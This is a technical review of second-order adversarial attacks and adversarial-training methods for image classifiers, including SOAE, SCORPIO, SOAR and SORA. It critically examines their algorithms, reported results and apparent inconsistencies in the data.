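This example also explains why the choice of attack could matter so much. PGD on the cross-entropy loss relies on the slope that the larger scores have flattened. One of AutoAttack's losses divides the gap between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change it. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network from another defence. The network kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

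Overconfidence may not be the whole cause of SOAR's collapse, and some other methods that penalise local geometry did not collapse. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of two CURE networks only from 41.4% to 38.50% and from 36.3% to 33.70%. Another method, local linearity regularisation, searches the budget for the point where the loss departs most from a straight line and penalises that departure. Its reported accuracy was 52.81%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%. Its penalty depends on the loss away from the image, which a Hessian computed at one point cannot capture.

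SCORPIO has some of the same protection. In the rescaled example, its search still finds the right direction because it depends only on the direction of g + Hv, not its length. The penalty then uses the true loss at the perturbed image, so it includes the full rise of 10. Training could still lower the penalty without making the network robust, by changing the shape of the loss so that g + Hv points the wrong way, much as happens in one-step adversarial training.

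Another remedy is to penalise the derivatives of the score gap, which grow with the scores. In the example, multiplying the scores by 10 raises the slope of the gap from 1 to 10. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalise both the gradient of the gap and the largest stretching factor of its Hessian. They tested the trained networks with PGD on two losses, one based on score gaps. On Fashion-MNIST, adding the Hessian term worked better than penalising the gradient alone, but adversarial training was still better at budgets up to 4.0.

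## The Krylov-subspace attack of Qian and colleagues, 2022 to 2024

The attack that Qian and colleagues published in 2022 returns to the inverse Hessian, moving the image along +H⁻¹g and approximating that direction with Hessian-vector products. By contrast, SCORPIO climbs the quadratic model without inverting H, and SOAR only bounds that model's maximum. Qian and colleagues call the resulting images second-order adversarial examples (SOAEs) and training on them second-order adversarial training (SOAT). The journal version, *Developing Hessian–Free Second–Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), keeps the algorithm and result tables and adds a few claims.

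They report that SOAE is stronger than AutoAttack on most adversarially trained networks. This would be surprising, because +H⁻¹g did worse than the gradient in both the quadratic model and the 2018 experiments.

### The group's 2021 attack

The group had started with a different second-order attack. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Defense Based on Second-order Adversarial Examples*, computed g and the whole matrix H at each image, then climbed the quadratic model in small signed steps:

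δ ← δ + α·sign(g + Hδ).

The gradient of the quadratic model Q is g + Hδ, so this is PGD on Q instead of on the loss. The attack limits the L2 length of δ, although signed steps are usually used with an L∞ budget. Because it follows the slope of Q, it doesn't need to invert H or choose a sign.

Qian and colleagues tested the attack on 500 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it succeeded on all of them. On MNIST, its perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.97, compared with 2.25 for PGD and 2.56 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The baselines look badly tuned, though. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the L2 length directly, so its perturbations should not be longer than PGD's. On CIFAR-10, the listed PGD perturbations change some pixel values by 0.58, although the stated limit was 0.3.

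The 2021 paper also contains a proof that second-order examples are stronger than PGD examples, but the proof has a sign error. It considers a two-class network, which gives the correct answer as long as the loss is below log 2. Let s = log 2 − L(x) be the rise in loss that the attacker needs, and let λ₁ be the top eigenvalue of H. If λ₁ is positive, the quadratic model can reach that rise only if

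‖δ‖ ≥ (‖g‖/λ₁)·(√(1 + 2λ₁s/‖g‖²) − 1).

Qian and colleagues write −s where s should be, so their lower bound is negative for every correctly classified image, or undefined if the number under the root is negative. They compare this bound with 8.4, the length of a perturbation that changes every MNIST pixel by 0.3, and conclude that the second-order attack needs a smaller perturbation. Even with the correct sign, the bound could not rank the two attacks, because it applies to any perturbation, however the attacker found it.

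Computing H explicitly is slow. For a CIFAR-10 image, *Deferred Poisoning*, a 2024 paper on corrupting training data, reports about 8 seconds for the full input Hessian and about 0.008 seconds for one Hessian-vector product. The 2021 attack needs only the product Hδ at each step, so Qian and colleagues could have kept its direction and stopped forming H. Instead, they changed the direction to H⁻¹g, which requires solving a linear system.

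### How SOAE works

Each outer iteration of SOAE solves Hδ = g approximately at the current image xₙ and then takes a step:

1. Compute the gradient g, and use g itself as the first guess for δ.
2. Estimate Hg from one more gradient, as (∇L(xₙ + ηg) − g)/η.
3. Compute the residual r₀ = g − Hg, which is the error of the first guess. Scale it to length 1 to get the first basis vector, v₁.
4. Multiply the newest basis vector by H, again with a finite difference. Subtract the components of the result along all earlier basis vectors, including the newest, and scale what remains to length 1. This gives the next basis vector.
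5. Among all vectors of the form g plus a combination of the basis vectors already multiplied by H, find the δ with the smallest residual ‖g − Hδ‖.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the residual is below τ times its starting length. Call the number of basis vectors in the combination m.
7. Move the image by (α/N)δ, where α is the total step size and N is the number of outer iterations. Clip the result to the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range.

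The attack then starts again from step 1 at the new image, N times in all.

The solver in steps 3 to 6 is the generalised minimal residual method (GMRES). Its advantage is that step 5 never uses H itself. The dot products from step 4 form a matrix with m + 1 rows and m columns, and minimising the residual over the allowed δ reduces to a least-squares problem with m unknowns. Qian and colleagues solve this problem with a QR decomposition, which reduces the matrix to triangular form and which they update each time the basis grows.

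In the earlier example, H = diag(10, 1) and g = (1, 1), so Hg is (10, 1) and the residual g − Hg is (−9, 0). The first basis vector is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by H gives (−10, 0), so adding 0.9 times the basis vector to g removes the whole residual. The result is δ = (0.1, 1), which is exactly H⁻¹g. One basis vector is enough because the first guess, g, was already right on the second axis, where the eigenvalue is 1.

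The result depends on the size of α, which neither version of the paper gives. If α is large, clipping in step 7 sends both values to the edge of the L∞ box, and the attack ends at the same corner as FGSM. If α is small, the image moves ten times as far along the second axis as along the first.

Three other settings control the accuracy and the amount of computation:

- **Difference step η.** The authors recommend at most 10⁻⁵. On MNIST the attack became clearly weaker above 10⁻⁴, and at 10⁻² most of the perturbed images no longer fooled the network.
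- **Tolerance τ.** A smaller τ gives a more exact solution but a larger m. The recommended range is 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, because accuracy under attack hardly changed between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ while the running time fell considerably.
- **Outer iterations N.** In their experiment, fewer than four iterations of SOAE were about as effective as PGD, which took 7 or 20 iterations to converge.

The text describes the first guess as a random perturbation, but the algorithm uses g. The choice makes a large difference when H has flat directions, because GMRES corrects the guess only within the range of H. With ten classes, a random guess for a CIFAR-10 image would have at least 3,062 independent components that the solver never changes, so noise could make up most of the final step. Starting from g avoids this, because the exact gradient has no component in the flat directions.

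### Reported attack strength

Qian and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and WideResNet classifiers at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and ran PGD for 20 steps. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | SOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.54 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| PGD | 80.64 | 42.86 | 40.59 | 38.19 |
| TRADES | 85.61 | 45.38 | 41.34 | 40.26 |
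| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 19.66 | 35.45 |
| SCORPIO | 86.58 | 49.56 | 39.27 | 38.75 |
| SOAT | 85.47 | 54.72 | 45.98 | 49.27 |

SOAE beat AutoAttack by 2.4 points on the PGD-trained network, and by 1.1 and 0.5 points on the TRADES and SCORPIO networks. AutoAttack was stronger by almost 16 points on the SOAR-trained network and by 3.3 points on the SOAE-trained network, although the authors mention only the SOAR exception. The WideResNet results follow the same pattern, and SOAE led by 3.5 points on the PGD-trained network.

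For larger images they took 100 classes from ImageNet. The leads there are bigger, and SOAE beats AutoAttack on all four defended networks.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | SOAE | SOAE's lead over AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.26 | 55.37 | 48.66 | 40.31 | 8.35 |
| TRADES | 82.91 | 56.09 | 47.25 | 40.05 | 7.20 |
| SOAR | 80.80 | 61.68 | 45.12 | 42.35 | 2.77 |
| SOAT | 84.50 | 62.84 | 52.99 | 47.90 | 5.09 |

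SOAE's lead of 8.35 points over AutoAttack is very large. MALT, the attack that picks its target classes with a linear estimate, beat AutoAttack by at most 0.07 points across nine robust models. More computation does not seem to help AutoAttack much. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, on one robust model, doubling the iterations of every component except Square Attack raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. If SOAE's lead is real, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least one test image in twelve on the PGD-trained ImageNet-100 network.

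Qian and colleagues also say they prove SOAE superior to PGD. Their argument is the loss-gap bound from the SCORPIO paper, which holds for every perturbation within the budget, including those PGD finds.

### Reported gains from training

Under AutoAttack, the SOAT-trained networks were more accurate than the PGD-trained ones in three of the comparisons, by 5.4 percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 4.9 for WideResNet and 4.3 on ImageNet-100. Their clean accuracy was also higher. On MNIST, however, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.10% with SOAT training and 49.10% with PGD training.

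The CIFAR-10 gain is over a weak baseline. In Yu and colleagues' study of activation functions, an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU units had 51.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, 5.4 points more than SOAT's 45.98%. The training recipes differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, but it shows that first-order training can beat SOAT's result.

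PGD also overstates the robustness of the SOAT network more than that of the PGD-trained network. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the SOAT network's accuracy by 8.7 points and the PGD-trained network's by 2.3. This suggests some gradient masking in the SOAT network, although much less than in the SOAR network, where accuracy drops by 36.4 points.

### How much computation SOAE takes

Qian and colleagues compare SOAE with PGD by counting outer iterations, which leaves out most of the computation. The table gives their values of m, the number of basis vectors, for each tolerance.

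| Images | τ = 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 | 26 | 43 | 71 | 152 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22 | 38 | 65 | 117 | 243 |
| ImageNet | 221 | 327 | 746 | 1,324 | 2,196 |

Each basis vector takes one new gradient, and each outer iteration takes two more for g and Hg. At τ = 10⁻³, one iteration on a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes 67 gradients and four take 268, compared with 20 for 20-step PGD. On ImageNet, four iterations take 2,992. According to the text, m = 15 is enough for the two smaller datasets, but every value listed in the table is higher.

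The difference would be just as large in training. PGD training used seven attack steps per example, so SOAT with four iterations at τ = 10⁻³ would compute about 38 times as many gradients for its attack. Qian and colleagues report neither the training time nor the settings they used.

Extra gradients alone probably don't explain the lead over PGD. In *SOAR*'s tests on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, going from 20 PGD steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 42.86% to 42.27%, and 1,000 steps lowered it only to 42.17%. Changing the loss had a much bigger effect. Targeted APGD, which uses gaps between class scores instead of cross-entropy, lowered it to 38.99%. An evaluator with 268 gradients per image would therefore do better to switch the loss than to keep running PGD.

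Qian and colleagues report that SOAE took an hour longer than AutoAttack on the whole CIFAR-10 dataset, although it should need much less computation. AutoAttack makes 9,727 passes through the network per image, by Melamed and colleagues' count, while SOAE's 268 gradients take 536 passes, one forward and one backward each. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Qian and colleagues solved the small equations with Numpy, a library that runs on the main processor instead of the graphics card. They may also have used more iterations or a smaller τ for the result tables than they recommend.

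GMRES keeps every basis vector, so the attack does need extra storage, although Qian and colleagues also say it needs none. The vectors take only 0.8 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 image at τ = 10⁻³, but about 450 megabytes for an ImageNet image, which would limit how many images an attacker can process at once.

### More basis vectors than the Hessian allows

The reported values of m are hard to reconcile with the rank of the Hessian. ResNet-18 and WideResNet normally use ReLU units, and the exact input Hessian of a ten-class ReLU network has rank at most nine. The first residual and every later basis vector lie in the range of H, so in exact arithmetic GMRES would finish with at most nine basis vectors, or 99 for a 100-class network, whatever the tolerance.

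Every value in the table exceeds these limits. At τ = 10⁻⁵, the CIFAR-10 value is 27 times the limit. The values also grow with image size, even though MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same number of classes and therefore the same limit. This growth would make sense if the solver were fitting errors spread across all the input directions.

Rounding is one likely source of error. Changing a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of 10⁻⁵ in a typical direction changes each value by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so for bright pixels the change is only about three times the smallest possible one. For an ImageNet image, the same distance changes each value by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than half the spacing, so most bright pixels would not change at all. The finite difference then measures H times a different vector from the intended one.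 The gradients also contain rounding errors, which are amplified when the method divides the difference between gradients by η. Double precision would avoid most of these errors, but neither version mentions it.

Kinks in the ReLU units are another possible source. In Lee and Chandrakasan's small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step with an L2 length of about 1.74 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units. If the share shrinks in proportion to the distance, a step of 10⁻⁵ switches about one unit in two million. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has roughly 560,000 units, so most products would cross no kink, but a few of the 65 probably would. When one does, the method divides a jump in the gradient by 10⁻⁵, and the result can look like very large curvature. This is a rough estimate, since the two networks differ.

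Morikuni and Rozložník (2017) show in *On GMRES for singular EP and GP systems* that GMRES can lose accuracy in practice when the matrix has no inverse, even in cases where, in theory, it will find a solution.

The journal version gives a different reason for choosing GMRES, which is that the Hessian is not symmetric. But a Hessian with continuous second derivatives is symmetric, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, and the exact Hessian of a ReLU network is symmetric everywhere except on the kinks. For a symmetric matrix, an older method called MINRES finds the same solution in exact arithmetic and stores only a few vectors. If Qian and colleagues did observe asymmetry, it came from errors in their finite differences, which would be further evidence that those errors were large.

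### If the steps are not H⁻¹g

If the products were accurate, meeting a tolerance of 10⁻³ would bring Hδ very close to g, and SOAE would closely follow +H⁻¹g. In the quadratic model, this direction has no advantage over the gradient in L2, so any advantage for SOAE would have to come from something the Hessian at the starting point does not describe.

If the products were inaccurate, δ solves a different system of equations. It might still be a good attack direction, but its success would not be evidence that the inverse Hessian helps.

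In the experiment with η, estimating curvature with a difference step of 0.01 made the attack fail on most MNIST images. That step is only about 1% of the maximum L2 length of 0.88 that the L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. This suggests that either the curvature changes greatly within the first 1% of the budget, in which case the quadratic model cannot describe the rest, or the attack works for reasons that have little to do with curvature.

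The steps may stay close to the gradient g, where the solver starts. Qian and colleagues call g a strong starting point because, in earlier studies, it lines up well with the direction of greatest curvature. That argument weakens the case for inverting H. If g were exactly an eigenvector of H, H⁻¹g would be g divided by its eigenvalue, and inverting H would only change the length of a gradient step.

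Steps close to the gradient would not explain a stronger attack, though. SOAE does not take signs, and unsigned steps tend to be worse under an L∞ limit. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* compared ordinary PGD with steps along the unsigned gradient on one robust model, using 100 steps and the same L∞ limit for both. The model kept 54% accuracy against ordinary PGD and 65% against the unsigned steps. With a large α, clipping would act like the sign function, but the attack would then resemble PGD with long steps.

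A better argument for SOAE is that the exact direction H⁺g pushes towards all the wrong classes equally, while PGD on cross-entropy favours the most probable one. For some images another wrong class has the nearer boundary, and an attack that pushes towards all of them might reach it when PGD does not. This could give SOAE an advantage over PGD, but an advantage over AutoAttack is harder to explain, because AutoAttack's targeted attacks already search for such examples by trying nine wrong classes in turn.

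Two tests would separate these explanations, but neither version reports them. For ten classes, ten gradients are enough to compute H⁺g exactly, so the authors could have measured the angle between H⁺g and their δ. They could also have replaced δ with g and kept everything else the same.

### Baseline figures that match other papers

Several of the baseline figures also appear in *SOAR*, but for a different network. Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 on ten-step PGD examples. Averaged over three training runs, it had 80.64% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 50.96% under FGSM and 42.86% under 20-step PGD. Qian and colleagues give the same three numbers for a ResNet-18 trained on seven-step PGD examples. Both papers also report 87.95% clean accuracy and 56.06% PGD accuracy for the SOAR network.

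So many matches to two decimal places are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that the authors copied baseline figures from the earlier paper, although in both versions they write that they trained the networks themselves. If they did copy them, the 42.86% under PGD and the 38.19% under SOAE may come from attacks on two different networks.

SOAE's lead over AutoAttack is also doubtful. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so the robust accuracy it reports cannot be higher than that under any one of them. Targeted APGD, one of the four, left 38.99% on the ResNet-10, so AutoAttack would leave at most that, not the 40.59% in the SOAE table. SOAE's lead would shrink from 2.4 points to at most 0.8, and could disappear.

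A more obvious problem is that at least one row of the MNIST table does not seem to describe MNIST. The row for a SOAR-trained ResNet-18 gives accuracies of 87.95% on clean images, 67.15% under FGSM, 56.06% under PGD and 18.25% under AutoAttack. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet-10 in *SOAR*, where the last figure is for targeted APGD rather than AutoAttack.

The other MNIST accuracies are also far lower than those in comparable work:

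| Network and training | Attack | L∞ budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard (SOAE paper) | FGSM | 0.031 | 0.07 |
| Small convolutional network, standard (Yao and colleagues) | FGSM | 0.1 | 60.37 |
| ResNet-18, PGD (SOAE paper) | PGD | 0.031 | 55.89 |
| L∞ adversarial training (Li and colleagues) | PGD | 0.3 | 92.5 |

In the group's 2021 paper, FGSM with a budget of 0.3, about ten times SOAE's, fooled a LeNet on only 54.1% of the images. The architecture may account for some of the difference, since an undefended deep ResNet could be more fragile than an undefended small network. It is a poor explanation for the adversarially trained networks, which trained on attacks with a budget as small as SOAE's. A different pixel scale would not explain the difference either, because the usual normalisation of MNIST stretches the pixel range to about 3.2 units, and a budget of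 8/255 in those units would be an even smaller change to the image.

The reported peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) do not fit the perturbation budget of 8/255. Qian and colleagues use PSNR, which is higher for smaller changes, to support their claim that SOAE's changes are the hardest to see. FGSM at 8/255 changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, which gives a PSNR of about 30 decibels. Their table lists 74.70 for FGSM on CIFAR-10, which would mean an average change of about a twentieth of one grey level. Confusing pixel scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 255 would raise the FGSM value to about 78, so it does not explain 74.70.

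The four MNIST PSNR values, with the second decimal dropped, match four in the 2021 paper, which used a different network and a budget of 0.3. The AutoAttack value is the 2021 paper's value for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The test of τ has a smaller inconsistency. Qian and colleagues write that SOAE brought the accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 "below 16%" for τ under 10⁻³, while their main table lists 0.08% for the same kind of network. Different values of α or N could explain this, but the paper does not state the values used for either result.

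### Citations without a test

No independent replication of SOAE appears to have been published by December 2026. Researchers still cite the paper. In 2026, for example, Teymourian and colleagues listed it among the methods that use second-order optimisation to strengthen adversarial training and distinguished it from their own work on fast training, but they did not evaluate the attack.

The claim that SOAE beats AutoAttack would be fairly easy to test. RobustBench publishes robust models with their accuracy under AutoAttack, so anyone with a working version of SOAE could run it on the images that those models still classify correctly after AutoAttack. They could check each success by confirming that the new image is within the perturbation budget and that the model mislabels it. Even a lead of one percentage point would mean about 100 new adversarial examples among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test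 images.

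## Curvature used only to set the step length: SORA, 2026

SORA (Second-Order Adaptive), by Teymourian and colleagues, is a training method meant to make training on one-step attacks reliable. It keeps the FGSM direction and uses curvature only to decide how far to move along it, whereas Qian and colleagues used curvature to choose the direction.

### Why one-step training collapses

Training on ten-step PGD takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch. FGSM training takes two of each, and ordinary training takes one. But FGSM training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

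In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saw PGD accuracy collapse from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, a single pass through the training data. More frequent checkpoints showed that the steep part of the fall lasted about 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse.

Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed network resists FGSM only at certain step lengths. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and another with SORA, both at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and attacked both networks at other budgets. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

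| Attack budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | SORA-trained, under FGSM | SORA-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 | 69.41 | 68.97 |
| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 | 63.95 | 62.72 |
| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 | 51.78 | 43.97 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 | 40.40 | 28.45 |
| 17/255 | 41.18 | 0.04 | 32.92 | 14.17 |

A longer step normally lowers accuracy more, but on the FGSM-trained network a step of 3/255 left 38% accuracy and a step of 5/255 left 91%, above the roughly 84% on clean images. The loss therefore rises and then falls along the FGSM direction, and the longer step overshoots the peak.

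Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting". If every training example lies at about the same distance from its clean image, the network can lower the loss at that distance without lowering it at shorter ones. In their experiments, training with a larger budget moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to longer steps, which supports this explanation. The idea has a precedent in FGSM-CKPT (2020), which uses extra forward passes to test several fractions of the FGSM step and trains on the one that causes the most errors.

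### PertAlign

SORA looks for the same problem by comparing two gradients. PertAlign is the cosine of the angle between the input gradient before the perturbation, g, and the input gradient after it, g′:

PertAlign = (g·g′)/(‖g‖‖g′‖).

It is 1 if both gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Both gradients require almost no extra computation during training. The attack already computes g to choose its direction. The weight update then backpropagates the loss at the perturbed image through the network, and extending that backward pass by one layer, to the input, gives g′.

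In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign, which compares the gradients at the clean image and at a randomly perturbed copy, began to fall at the same time, although Teymourian and colleagues say that PertAlign gives earlier warning than other measures. The disadvantage of GradAlign is that it needs an extra gradient.

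A lemma connects PertAlign to the Hessian. After a short step αv, the gradient is about g + αHv. Only the part of Hv perpendicular to g can turn it, and for small α the angle is α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α²‖(Hv)⊥‖²/‖g‖².

This is zero when Hv is parallel to g, which Teymourian and colleagues write as v ∥ H⁺g. They take this condition to mean that the perturbation should follow the best second-order direction, and they interpret a fall in PertAlign as a sign that the FGSM direction no longer follows it.

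The lemma is correct, but this interpretation is wrong. The condition identifies directions along which the gradient does not change direction, and these are not necessarily the ones that raise the loss most. In the earlier example with H = diag(10, 1), g = (1, 1) and a budget of 1, a step along +H⁻¹g has a PertAlign of exactly 1 and raises the quadratic model by 1.64. The trust-region step raises it by 6.05, although its PertAlign is only 0.77.

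Any v with Hv = 0 also meets the condition. Because H has low rank, a ten-class ReLU network has at least 3,063 independent directions of this kind at a CIFAR-10 image. The gradient is perpendicular to all of them, so the quadratic model predicts that a perturbation along any of them would leave the loss unchanged, even though its PertAlign would be perfect.

PertAlign can miss curvature too. In a two-class ReLU network, all the exact curvature lies along g, so a short step cannot change the gradient's direction, however strongly the loss curves. PertAlign is useful as a warning that the gradient has changed direction within the length of the attack, but it does not measure how good the attack is.

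### Deriving the step length

SORA's step rule doesn't depend on the H⁺g reading. Let p = sign(g), the FGSM direction. A step of length α along p changes the quadratic model by

Q(αp) = α‖g‖₁ + ½α²pᵀHp.

If pᵀHp is negative, the loss bends downward along p and Q peaks at

α* = ‖g‖₁/(−pᵀHp).

The two gradients are enough to estimate this. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ after a trial step α. Write ρ = p·g′/‖g‖₁ for the fraction of the slope that remains. Since g′ ≈ g + αHp, this fraction is 1 + αpᵀHp/‖g‖₁, and therefore

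α* = α/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 1 or more, the loss is straight or bends upward, so the model has no peak ahead and the rule takes the longest allowed step. The rule is a one-dimensional Newton step with the sign handled correctly for an attacker.

Inputs A and B from the first section show both cases. Each has slope 1, and the second derivative is +4 at A and −4 at B. After a trial step of 0.1, the slope at B is 0.6, so the rule gives a step of 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25, exactly where the loss peaks. At A, the slope rises to 1.4 after the same trial step, so the rule uses the full budget of 0.5.

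If SORA used the exact Hessian of a ReLU classifier, its rule would almost always choose the longest step, because that Hessian has no downward curvature. SORA can detect a peak only because it computes its two gradients at points far enough apart for the perturbation to cross kinks between the classifier's linear pieces.

### From the formula to SORA

For each batch, SORA does the following:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to ε to every input value, and compute g and p at the resulting image.
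2. Draw a separate step length for each input value, uniformly between 0 and α*, and move that value in the direction given by p.
3. Clip the result to the valid pixel range, but not to the budget ε.
4. Update the weights on this image, and keep g′ from the same backward pass.
5. Add 5% of the new ρ to 95% of its running average, and use the average to set α* for the next batch.

The step length therefore comes from earlier batches and is the same for all images in a batch, apart from the random draws. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by noting that the collapse affects all images at once and that the weights change little between updates. But as a result, SORA follows the average curvature of the loss during training and does not adapt to the curvature around each image.

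SORA also replaces the trial step in the numerator with a constant, α₀ = 0.02, and caps α* at 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the cap is 16/255, so SORA shortens the step only when less than about 68% of the slope remains. If the slope has fallen to zero, α* is 5.1/255 and the average step is about 2.6/255, close to the step lengths at which the collapsed network was vulnerable.

Teymourian and colleagues say that the constant does not affect the proof if it is small enough, but it does change the step length. Suppose the loss is quadratic along p, with its peak at distance P. The average step is α*/2, so ρ = 1 − α*/(2P). With this ρ, SORA's formula makes α* settle at √(2α₀P), or at the cap if that is lower. Below the cap, SORA only halves its step when P falls to a quarter of its value. The step changes in the right direction, but it is no longer chosen to reach the peak of the quadratic model.

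### Accuracy and training time

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA on six datasets with the same settings throughout. The table shows results for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of 28×28 colorectal tissue images in nine classes. The budget is 8/255 and accuracies are in per cent. N-FGSM starts from larger random noise than usual and does not clip the resulting perturbation to the budget. NuAT penalises differences between the class scores of clean and perturbed images, and ELLE penalises departures of the loss from a straight line.

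| Training | Forward / backward passes | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: PGD | PathMNIST: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 / 2 | 83.80 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 36.54 | 1.94 | 0.42 |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 79.05 | 48.73 | 43.95 | 74.86 | 18.84 | 1.90 |
| NuAT | 4 / 2 | 75.09 | 50.28 | 45.90 | 82.73 | 25.69 | 10.43 |
| ELLE | 3 / 2 | 83.74 | 45.10 | 40.63 | 79.80 | 40.52 | 34.60 |
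| SORA | 2 / 2 | 79.90 | 48.64 | 43.83 | 84.88 | 43.56 | 35.54 |
| PGD, two steps | 3 / 3 | 83.78 | 46.86 | 42.30 | 83.49 | 47.50 | 40.84 |
| PGD, ten steps | 11 / 11 | 79.37 | 50.60 | 46.15 | 77.62 | 54.47 | 50.70 |

SORA's main achievement was avoiding collapse on every dataset and network design. N-FGSM collapsed only on PathMNIST, where SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 16 to 34 points higher across four convolutional designs. N-FGSM was slightly more robust in 12 of the 16 comparisons on the two CIFAR datasets, TinyImageNet and TissueMNIST (a set of kidney-cell images), but SORA had higher clean accuracy in all 16, usually by about one point.

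On ImageNet-100, SORA reached 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.38% and 15.52% for N-FGSM. These figures come from a single run. ELLE, SORA's closest fast rival on PathMNIST, needs about twice the training time and three times the memory.

Two-step PGD is a stronger competitor, though it needs one more gradient per batch. On PathMNIST, the dataset where adapting the step length mattered most, taking a second step worked better than using the second gradient to set the length of a single step. Two-step PGD beat SORA there under AutoAttack by 3 to 9 points with all four convolutional designs, and by 17 points with a small vision transformer (43.09% to 25.74%).

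Teymourian and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step training may be better when computation is not a major concern. They also note that some competing methods come close to SORA after tuning. With a stronger penalty, ELLE reached 44.21% under PGD on PathMNIST, but the same setting lowered its CIFAR-10 figure from 45.10% to 40.70%.

### How much the curvature contributes

On CIFAR-10, the curvature estimate had almost no effect. After a few early batches, the step length stayed at its allowed maximum for the rest of training, so SORA in effect used random steps with a fixed range. Its CIFAR-10 results are therefore evidence for random perturbations rather than for second-order information.

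SORA kept adjusting the step on PathMNIST. Removing the step rule lowered PGD accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random draws lowered it only to 45.35%. This suggests that step length matters much more than variety in the step, although Teymourian and colleagues stress both.

A shorter fixed step gives part of the same benefit. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. Unlike a fixed step, SORA's rule finds a suitable length for each dataset without a separate search.

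SORA still depends on the constant α₀. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced SORA's PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%, because the step then shortens only when less than about 20% of the slope remains. Teymourian and colleagues calibrated α₀ on PathMNIST, where SORA's gains are largest, so that dataset is not an independent test of its fixed settings. TissueMNIST and ImageNet-100 are better tests because they did no tuning on them.

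Catastrophic overfitting is less of a problem for the L2 version of SORA. In *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari observe that at small budgets it occurs mainly under L∞, and they prevent it by changing the norm during training. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, SORA kept 53.72% accuracy under ten-step PGD, about 12 points below the figure for one-step SCORPIO at the same budget, though the training recipes differ.

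### Preventing the collapse without curvature

Pan locates the problem in the weights. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while PGD accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value. Training on one-step examples therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. This fits with epsilon overfitting, since a network can keep its loss low at the training distance while becoming vulnerable closer to the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that the network overfits to the perturbation as it would to the trigger in a backdoor attack.

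Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. When added to a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, the reset prevented collapse in all four runs and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. It failed with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

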